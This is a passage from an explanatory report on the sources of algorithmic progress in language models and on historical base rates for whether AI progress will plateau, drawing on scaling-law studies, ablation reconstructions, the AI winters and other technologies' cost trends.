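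However, both comparisons measure how much more efficiently a model can be trained to a fixed level of ability. A model that trains 35 times as fast to a loss of 3.28 is still only about as good as the smallest GPT-2. The same efficiency gain would let a frontier company train a much more capable model on the same budget, but only if the methods keep working at a scale thousands of times larger than any the contest has tested.

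## Whether past gains came from many small changes or a few large ones

The speedrun improved one small model, mostly through small changes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models in general. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It estimated a total gain of around 22,000x for the years from 2014, when the earliest model with known training compute appeared. Later papers often give the same figure for the period starting in 2012.

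Hundreds of modest improvements could have produced a gain of that size, which would support the compounding view. But the gain could also have come from one or two large ideas, from growth in compute that made old ideas more effective, or from better training data. Each explanation implies that AI progress could plateau in a different way.

### The 22,000x estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law in which methods improve at a steady rate:

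L = A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the time in years. The growth rates g and h measure improvement in methods, so they account for the difference if a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same N and D. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so efficiency grows at the rate g + h.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to gains of 6.3x to 1.8x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues called the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. They estimated the gain from the Transformer at 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2x is about 20 percent of 22,000x,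 so most of the progress would have come from elsewhere.

The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can bias the result if developers decide how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with better methods might stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead. Small models would then do surprisingly well, and the fit would underestimate the effect of scale and overestimate the effect of time. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the bias is in the opposite direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could look like 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on how developers behave.

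A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in those experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the rate is nine times too high. Because gains compound, correcting the whole estimate by that factor would shrink it from 22,000x to about 3x, which is less than the 7.2x for the Transformer alone. The correction is probably smaller, and Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

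Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since called this criticism potentially devastating. Ho still guesses that software progress, including gains made after pretraining, is about 10x a year. The evidence includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general-knowledge exam. Such comparisons imply progress of 2x to 5x a year. But Ho also finds progress this fast hard to explain. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer model's training would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different.

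### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x gain by adding up known innovations. In their ablation experiments, no single change gained as much as 2x. Even switching from stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer, to the modern AdamW gained only 1.67x. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gained 7.9x after accounting for overlap between them.

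Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other papers for three things they had not tested. These were better datasets (3x), better tokenizers (1.6x), and the mixture-of-experts design (2x), in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many subnetworks. The total is

7.9 × 3 × 1.6 × 2 ≈ 76

which is 290 times too small.

The missing gain could lie at larger scales. These experiments compared models at roughly the performance a Transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, and a typical notable model in 2023 used about ten million times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how fast each family's reducible loss fell as compute grew. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for 2017-style Transformers and 0.093 for modern ones, so most of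 the improvement came from the switch to Transformers rather than from later refinements.

With those exponents, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

so ten times the compute makes its advantage about 1.9 times as large. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a loss of 2.5, which takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute to reach, the advantage was 29x, as the formula predicts (7.9 × 100^0.28 ≈ 29).

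The other scale-dependent innovation corrected a mistake in how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, named after Jared Kaplan, that put most of any increase into the model. Ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla study's rule, which replaced it in 2022, increases both equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute. The two rules give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the difference grows as models get larger. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves about a fifth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level.

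Extended to that level, the reconstruction looks like this.

| Change | Gain | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000x. Better data, better tokenizers or many small, unmeasured innovations could explain the difference.

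Growth in compute can also look like many new ideas. If researchers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained bigger ones, their methods would still seem to improve every year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with steadily more compute, improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant 2x advantage over ordinary Transformers.

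A commenter in a later online discussion of the study doubted that this fully explains the 22,000x. Ho and colleagues' data include models trained with similar compute in different years, so their fit could in principle separate the effect of new methods from that of growing scale. In practice it separates them poorly, because compute rose so closely with time in the data.

### Extrapolating from small models

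The biggest weakness of the reconstruction is that its totals are for about 10^22 FLOP, but the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Anson Ho describes an earlier version's extrapolation over five orders of magnitude as heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the curves tied to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The total then ranges from 485x to 35,860x.

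The estimated total gain has also changed between versions of the study. An early version extrapolated to 2025's compute, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites 21,400x from an earlier version, Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract gives 6,930x, and the current version gives 3,360x. The share from scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90 percent across versions and remained a majority in the sensitivity tests. That makes the share more believable than the total, though both depend on the same extrapolated curves.

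The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably do best with much longer ones.

Other evidence suggests that the gain from mixture of experts also depends on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain over ordinary Transformers keeps growing with compute, with estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ widely, but either would make mixture of experts a third large innovation.

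However, an innovation can depend on scale without being large or rare. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes architectural changes whose gains rise with compute, the best reaching 1.55x at 10^20 FLOP. The optimizer in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* also helps more at larger scales, with a gain of about 1.4x. Nobody knows whether either trend continues up to frontier models. If several such trends did, a field could get large gains from ideas that looked minor in their first tests.

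### The case for data

Ho and colleagues' equation doesn't separate better methods from better text, since either lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. Beren Millidge of Zyphra argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 with practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge credits this almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people care about and test. Companies' spending suggests that they also think data matters. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

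Patel and Han's experiment tests this more directly, because it combined recipes and datasets from different years. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest was the recipe for the open model OLMo 2 and UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection chosen by software that predicts which pages will make a model better. At 10^19 FLOP, data gave a 12.0x gain and recipes gave 3.7x, so data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

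These gains overlap too. When Patel and Han compared the oldest pair directly with the newest, efficiency had improved by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in six years. This is a better estimate of the combined pace than 1.9x a year, the product of the two gains.

New datasets and recipes were also not reliably better than the ones before them. The Pile, a dataset that mixes web pages with patents, scientific papers and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. Some of this is noise, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which gave the Pile's patents little chance to help.

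The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data for frontier models, which use more than a million times as much compute. A small model can store little of its training text, so it gains a lot from clean data, while a large one can tolerate a lot of low-quality text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think better training recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and a test on small models captures almost none of the value of the many innovations that prevent this.

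People disagree about whether data or architecture explains more of the progress partly because they measure different things. Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data only slightly improves a model's predictions on a fixed set of pages, the measure Ho and colleagues used. It helps much more on benchmarks and in practical use. So the Transformer could explain most of the improvement in pretraining loss, while better data could explain much of the improvement in what people can do with the models.

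The line between data and algorithms isn't always clear, either. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that synthetic data comes from better algorithms. The Go program AlphaGo Zero generated all of its training data by playing against itself, and most people would call that an advance in algorithms. Likewise, a set of math problems for reinforcement learning is of little use until someone works out how to train a model on it.

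### A tally by category

Byrnes separates the improvements by type. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes credits changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps a 10x gain in efficiency since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for five refinements in the Gundlach study, and another 2x for tricks missing from that study. The other categories are methods that let models handle long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning, which are important but hard to express as efficiency.

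As a check, Byrnes splits up the roughly 600-fold drop in the cost of matching GPT-2:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for hardware) × 8 (data) = 600

The 6x for hardware is lower than the rough factor of 10 given earlier. Byrnes guessed the other numbers, choosing them to be plausible and to fit the total, so the tally is possible but unconfirmed.

The tally is incompatible with Amodei's figure of about 4x a year, if that rate had held for long. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys so many chips that connecting them cuts this to 40 percent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. The company might record a 1.5x improvement in its methods, but an outsider who counts the new chips at the usual 60 percent has already included that gain under compute. Other commenters replied that Amodei was estimating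 the current rate, which could be much faster than in 2020 because far more people now work on the problem.

Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, asked for corrections. One commenter objected that the field has produced more than 40 innovations and that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many of the others, and the Muon optimizer alone may provide a 2x gain. One of the study's researchers replied that these came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

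The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021. It matched two public model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in Gopher's published description obviously explains this, and outsiders often can't tell what caused such a gap. DeepMind could have made many small unpublished improvements. Byrnes suggests that better data was the cause instead, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books.

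### Comparing companies

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. It attributes the differences between models to four sources: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to each model.

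Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5x between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.5x a year. The gaps between developers were much larger. Among smaller models, the most efficient developer got up to 61 times as much out of its compute as the small developers used as the baseline. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. These differences reflect data and learning from stronger models as well as algorithms, so they don't show how much each contributed.

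At the frontier, compute mattered most. It accounted for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 percent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between those two models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

However, GPT-4.5 is a questionable basis for this conclusion, because it was unusually large and, by the study's own measure, inefficient for an OpenAI model. The data also end in March 2025, when reinforcement learning was only beginning to produce large gains. Whitfill's objection applies here too, as it does to any study that infers efficiency from models that companies chose to build. The study isn't fully independent support for Gundlach and colleagues, since Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both papers, as well as Ho and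 colleagues' paper.

The best recent support for many small changes is an AI company's account of its own work. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a training recipe more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading models with public weights. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. The company started with a few big bets, but attributes the result to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. If there were 30 changes, an average gain of about 8 percent each would compound to 10x.

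Magic chose the comparison and wrote most of the tests around the skills it cares about, such as coding and research. It could not compare itself with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models are closed and who may have found many of the same improvements. Its account also supports part of the opposing case, because many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones.

### What each answer means for a plateau

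If a few large ideas produced most of the gain, progress depends on finding another. The Transformer alone makes up 72 percent of Gundlach and colleagues' total. The next idea of similar importance for practical ability may have been reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought thinks probably caused the biggest single leap of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10x more pretraining compute. Reasoning models came about seven years after the Transformer, so a field that relied on such ideas could go most of a decade between them.

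A dependence on compute is more worrying in the near term, because compute growth may slow within a few years. In the earlier worked example, software kept improving 3x a year, and a fall in compute growth from 4x to 1.4x a year cut AI progress to 58 percent of its old pace. But some of that 3x may be the Transformer's growing advantage over methods nobody uses any more. Excluding the Chinchilla correction, which can't happen twice, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues count between 2017 and 2023 improved on the Transformer by only 2.6x, or about 1.2x a year. With software improving at 1.2x a year, the same slowdown in compute would cut progress to 33 percent of its old pace. The result is therefore sensitive to what the measured 3x includes, though 33 percent is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out data and reinforcement learning.

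Forethought makes a similar comparison using the study's earlier figures. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, methods would have improved 155x instead of 21,400x, and most of the 155x gain would still have come from the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives algorithmic progress's past dependence on growing compute as one reason to doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development.

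Past gains depended on compute, but other methods might also have worked. Researchers looked for methods that improve with scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that do well with a fixed amount of it, and there may be many that nobody has looked for. Forethought also notes that each increase in compute may make a new set of methods useful, so if growth stopped at a much higher level than today's, researchers might still have many methods to explore.

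If data produced most of the gain, future progress depends on where the next improvements in data come from. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and choosing better pages from a fixed supply can yield only limited gains. Companies can pay experts to write new material, but Millidge thinks that covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow. Models can also generate text, but this takes compute, and Patel and Han did not test how well it works. Anson Ho observes that AI improved in the year before early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If he is right, a shortage of chips may limit progress less than feared, but a shortage of text could still limit it.

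The small refinements may matter most for keeping large training runs stable. Magic's first attempts to scale up kept failing until the company fixed its numerical precision, its settings and many bugs. Such work barely shows up in measures of efficiency, but companies could not have used the extra compute without it. So even if small refinements explain little of the measured gain, without new ones the next tenfold increase in compute might yield much less than the last.

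## How often technologies keep improving

The explanations for AI's past gains conflict, and each suggests a different way for progress to end. Forecasters can avoid choosing among them by using a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases (the reference class). For example, they might ask how often a technology that has improved for fourteen years improves for another five. The answer is only a starting point, and it depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar.

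### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that it rises each day with the same unknown probability, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. After s sunrises in a row, the chance of n more is

∫ p^(s+n) dp / ∫ p^s dp = (s + 1) / (s + n + 1)

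with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, and AI has not had a lasting stall in the 14 years since. If we apply Laplace's rule of succession and treat each year as one trial, the chance of five more years without a stall is 15/20, or 75 percent, and the chance of ten more is 15/25, or 60 percent.

AI research as a field is much older, dating from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Its 70 years include two long downturns, known as AI winters. The rule puts the risk of another downturn in the next year at (downturns + 1) / (years + 2), which is 3/72, or about 4 percent. The chance of five years without one is then 81 percent.

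Other choices of start date and of what counts as a stall give very different results.

| Start of the record | Years | Stalls counted | Chance of five more years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, release of ChatGPT | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 2017, the Transformer | 9 | 0 | 67% |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 | 0 | 75% |
| 2012, counting the lull after GPT-4 | 14 | 1 | 55% |
| 1993, end of the second winter | 33 | 0 | 87% |
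| 1956, counting both winters | 70 | 2 | 81% |
| 1956, counting neither winter | 70 | 0 | 93% |

None of the start dates is neutral. People start counting in 2012 because AI research began to go well then, which guarantees an unbroken record. Starting in 1956 avoids this bias but includes decades when researchers had tiny computers and mostly used other methods. Starting in 2022 leaves out most of the evidence. The lull after GPT-4 lasted about a year and a half, too short to count as a plateau.

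The unit of time matters little. Counting months instead of years since 2012 gives a 169/229, or 74 percent, chance of five more years without a stall. But switching from time to compute can matter a lot. If training compute has quadrupled every year, it has grown by about 8.4 factors of ten since 2012. Five more years at that pace would add 3.0, with a 76 percent chance of no stall. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, five years would add just 0.7, and the chance would be 93 percent. Slower compute growth makes AI less likely to hit a hard limit within five years, but only because developers would approach it more slowly.

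Laplace's starting assumption is also too pessimistic here. It implies that in 2012, before there was any track record, deep learning had a 50 percent chance of stalling within a year. Starting with a 5 percent chance instead would raise today's estimate of the chance of five more good years from 75 percent to 87 percent.

Reasonable choices therefore give roughly 75 to 90 percent for five years. Part of that range depends on what happened in the AI winters.

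### What stopped in the AI winters

The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the two main winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The first followed several disappointments. A US government committee reported in 1966 that machine translation had made little progress, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI's discoveries had not had the impact researchers promised, and the government ended support for AI at most British universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut its AI funding at about the same time, partly out of frustration with a speech-understanding program.

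In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules) and specialized computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987. Expert systems were also hard to maintain because someone had to keep revising the rules. A large US military program, which spent $1 billion on computing and AI over a decade, cancelled new AI spending in 1988.

In both winters, results fell short of promises before funders cut the money. Funders lost patience with the whole field after particular methods disappointed people, so nobody found out how quickly well-funded researchers would have replaced those methods. It would therefore be misleading to say that ideas ran out. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert systems boom with the current one and notes that busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. A plateau means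 that progress stalls despite continued spending, so the winters are at best doubtful examples of one.

Some AI capabilities also kept improving. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical case studies updated until 2020, includes the rating of the best chess program in each year from 1984 to 2018. That rating rose steadily, including during the second AI winter. During that winter, LeCun trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, using the type of network that AlexNet later made famous. According to the subtitle of *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, AI got more interesting after people stopped caring.

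This evidence favors counting fewer than two stalls since 1956, which raises the estimate above 81 percent. But the history it comes from has gaps. Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders wrote most accounts of the field, usually from an American perspective. The winters also show that a technology with many unexplored ideas can lose its funding for years. Today's developers spend far more than those of the 1980s, so they have more to lose if they disappoint customers or investors.

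### How well past trends predicted later ones

AI has had only one deep learning boom, so researchers who want more cases have to look at other technologies. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 of them, from transistors to beer. They fitted a formula to the data up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

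The most accurate of the six formulas tested was Wright's law, slightly ahead of Moore's law. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of airplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasts became less reliable further into the future, with the square root of the logarithmic error growing by about 2.5 percentage points a year. For example, based on data up to 2009, solar electricity was forecast to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a likely range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

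Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved the method by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year's cost is last year's, plus the trend, plus a random shock that never goes away. If forecasters estimate the trend from m yearly changes and look τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks accumulating over time. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it dominates in long forecasts. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error after 20 years is about three times the error after five. In more than 6,000 test forecasts, errors grew at close to the predicted rate, but they were larger than this simple version predicts because good and bad years tend to cluster. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast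 at horizons beyond about eleven years.

The same method gives the chance that bad luck will look like a plateau. Solar modules had been getting about 10 percent cheaper a year since 1980, with large swings. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply about a 14 percent chance that modules would be no cheaper after five years, even if the underlying trend continued. Solar costs had recently risen for several years at the end of Nagy and colleagues' data, and industry experts correctly expected the rise to be temporary. For transistors, whose cost fell by about 40 percent a year, the chance of five years without a decline was around 0.1 percent. AI has improved at a pace closer to that of transistors, so five flat years would be hard to explain as bad luck.

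These studies provide less evidence about how often technologies stop improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. That is one in five, from a database made up largely of technologies whose progress someone had chosen to track. They could also have dropped a technology that improved early and then stalled for decades. Many of the series are also short. The data on chemicals, which make up much of the sample, stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so any later stall is missing.

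Another problem is that inputs kept growing along with progress. Cumulative production rose exponentially in almost every case, and when that happens, Moore's law and Wright's law make nearly the same predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when growth in production slows. Suppose cost falls 10 percent a year while cumulative production grows 30 percent a year. If production growth drops to 10 percent, Moore's law still predicts a 10 percent fall in cost, but Wright's law predicts only about 3.8 percent. AI may soon be in this position, with compute growing more slowly than it has since 2010. The historical record contains few such cases, because annual production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues'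 data.

### The effort behind a steady trend

Moore's law is the usual example of progress that continued despite repeated warnings that it would end. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much research that took. It adds up research spending by dozens of chip companies and equipment makers, then divides the total by the wages of college graduates to get an effective number of researchers.

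By 2014, research effort on chips was 18 times as high as in 1971, while chip density was growing at about the same rate. Research productivity, the growth produced by each unit of effort, therefore fell by an average of 6.8 percent a year. The increase in effort ranges from 8 to 26 times, depending on how broadly chip research is defined. In the published paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for seed yields, and has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s in the US economy as a whole.

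Chip density kept doubling every two years with the help of a research effort that kept growing. At the difficulty of 2014, an effort the size of 1971's would have raised density by only about 2 percent a year, doubling it every 36 years. One objection is that steady exponential growth is an odd thing to expect from constant effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling took many more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but the dependence on growing effort still matters for forecasts.

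Moore's law shows that people can keep a trend going through diminishing returns as long as they can afford to keep increasing the input. The chip industry could do this because its research effort had to grow by only about 7 percent a year, a rate companies can sustain for decades. AI's training compute has grown about 300 percent a year, which companies can't sustain for that long. Moore's law is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, although the comparison is loose because research effort and compute are different inputs.

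### Trends that leveled off

Some technologies never had much of a trend. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a lasting decline. Power plants that burn coal turn roughly a third of its energy into electricity, so even a large improvement, to two thirds, would only double the output. Anyone could calculate that ceiling in advance. Nuclear power had no obvious ceiling, but its cost in the US still rose by a factor of two or three. For several decades, experts forecast costs about a third of the actual ones.

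Airliner speed is a more worrying precedent, because it leveled off after a period of very fast progress. According to AI Impacts, the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, then by 129 a year until 1976. But the first successful jet airliners, in the late 1950s, already cruised a little below the speed of sound, and today's airliners fly no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel, and it was too loud to fly supersonically over land.

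Airliners stopped getting faster because airlines could make more money from larger and more efficient airplanes, though engineers still knew how to build fast ones. Those larger, more efficient airplanes kept improving. Anyone plotting airliner speed in 1960 would have seen a steep rise and no sign that it would stop. Something similar could happen in AI if making models smarter stopped being worth the cost, while companies kept making them cheaper and faster. Capability would plateau while the industry continued to thrive.

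Even bigger leaps have led to long pauses. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how Egyptian builders went from structures about 13 meters tall to the 146.5-meter Great Pyramid in roughly a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. In the 1850s, British warships were growing so quickly that the best-fitting curve implied ships of infinite size by the late 1860s. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel then launched the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship weighing about five times as much as any ship before it. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

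### Smooth progress and jumps

Trends are also more useful to forecasters when technologies improve smoothly. In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on LessWrong whether they usually do. Christiano argued that when many people compete to improve something valuable, someone usually builds a slightly worse version before anyone builds a very good one, so progress looks gradual. Yudkowsky replied that trends look smooth mainly when people choose what to graph after the fact. He gave the example that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon.

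If Christiano is right, a plateau in AI would probably come gradually, and the pace of the last few years is a good guide to the next few. If Yudkowsky is right, a lull in AI progress would be a poor guide to what comes next, because one idea could end it, and a fast stretch would be an equally poor guide.

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, counting a jump as large if it brought at least a century of progress at the previous rate all at once. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend, and such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

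Jumps were far more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. Counting smaller and less clear jumps, product features averaged 4.6 per trend and all other measures averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's argument, since people put less effort into the size of a ship than into what it earns. Neither of the AI trends studied had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. AlexNet, which people remember as a revolution, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered just two years.

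Grace also shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden result. Airplanes got faster from 1903 onward, but they did not shorten the Atlantic crossing until they could fly far enough to make it. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI agents might pass a similar threshold if they became reliable enough to finish a long project. Until then, their economic value would stay nearly flat even as their reliability improved.

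About 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. So even if jumps directly contribute only a small part of progress, they often mark the start of a faster period. This supports Yudkowsky's view more than the 14 percent figure does.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely an AI was to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of only two, but it suggests that smooth trends may not prevent surprises.

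### Past claims that deep learning had plateaued

People have announced a plateau in deep learning several times. In March 2022, for example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus had mainly argued that deep learning alone would not produce reliable reasoning. That claim is narrower than the title and has held up better.

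The next wave of skepticism came in late 2024, when news outlets reported that the leading companies' newest models had improved less than the companies had hoped. In March 2025, Carlini recalled people saying six months earlier that nothing better than GPT-4 was coming. The skeptics were partly right about pretraining, but reinforcement learning was already replacing it as the main source of progress, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model R1 showed.

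By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators who had expected a leap had concluded that progress was ending.

Since all three claims were wrong, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 5 chance of being right. This figure is rough because the three cases are the famous ones and aren't independent. We would also expect false alarms before a real plateau. There were many before airliner speeds stopped rising, or would have been if anyone had been watching. The three cases are mainly useful for showing what a false alarm looks like. Each followed one disappointing release or one method's weakening returns, and was based on months of evidence rather than years.

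Optimists have a poor record too. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicting in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether such episodes should make people discount today's forecasts. These failures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a confident date. But a forecaster has to judge both how far AI has to go, which Minsky got wrong, and whether it will keep improving, which the people who announced plateaus got wrong.

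### From continued progress to a particular bar

Laplace's rule can also estimate the chance of reaching a goal by a given date, if each year without success counts as a failed attempt. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence that costs no more than human labor. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years. The rule then gives an 80 percent chance (65/81) of failing for another 16 years, and so a 20 percent chance of success by the end of 2036.

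Davidson rejected this result because the same rule gives implausibly high odds of early success for such an ambitious project. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent.

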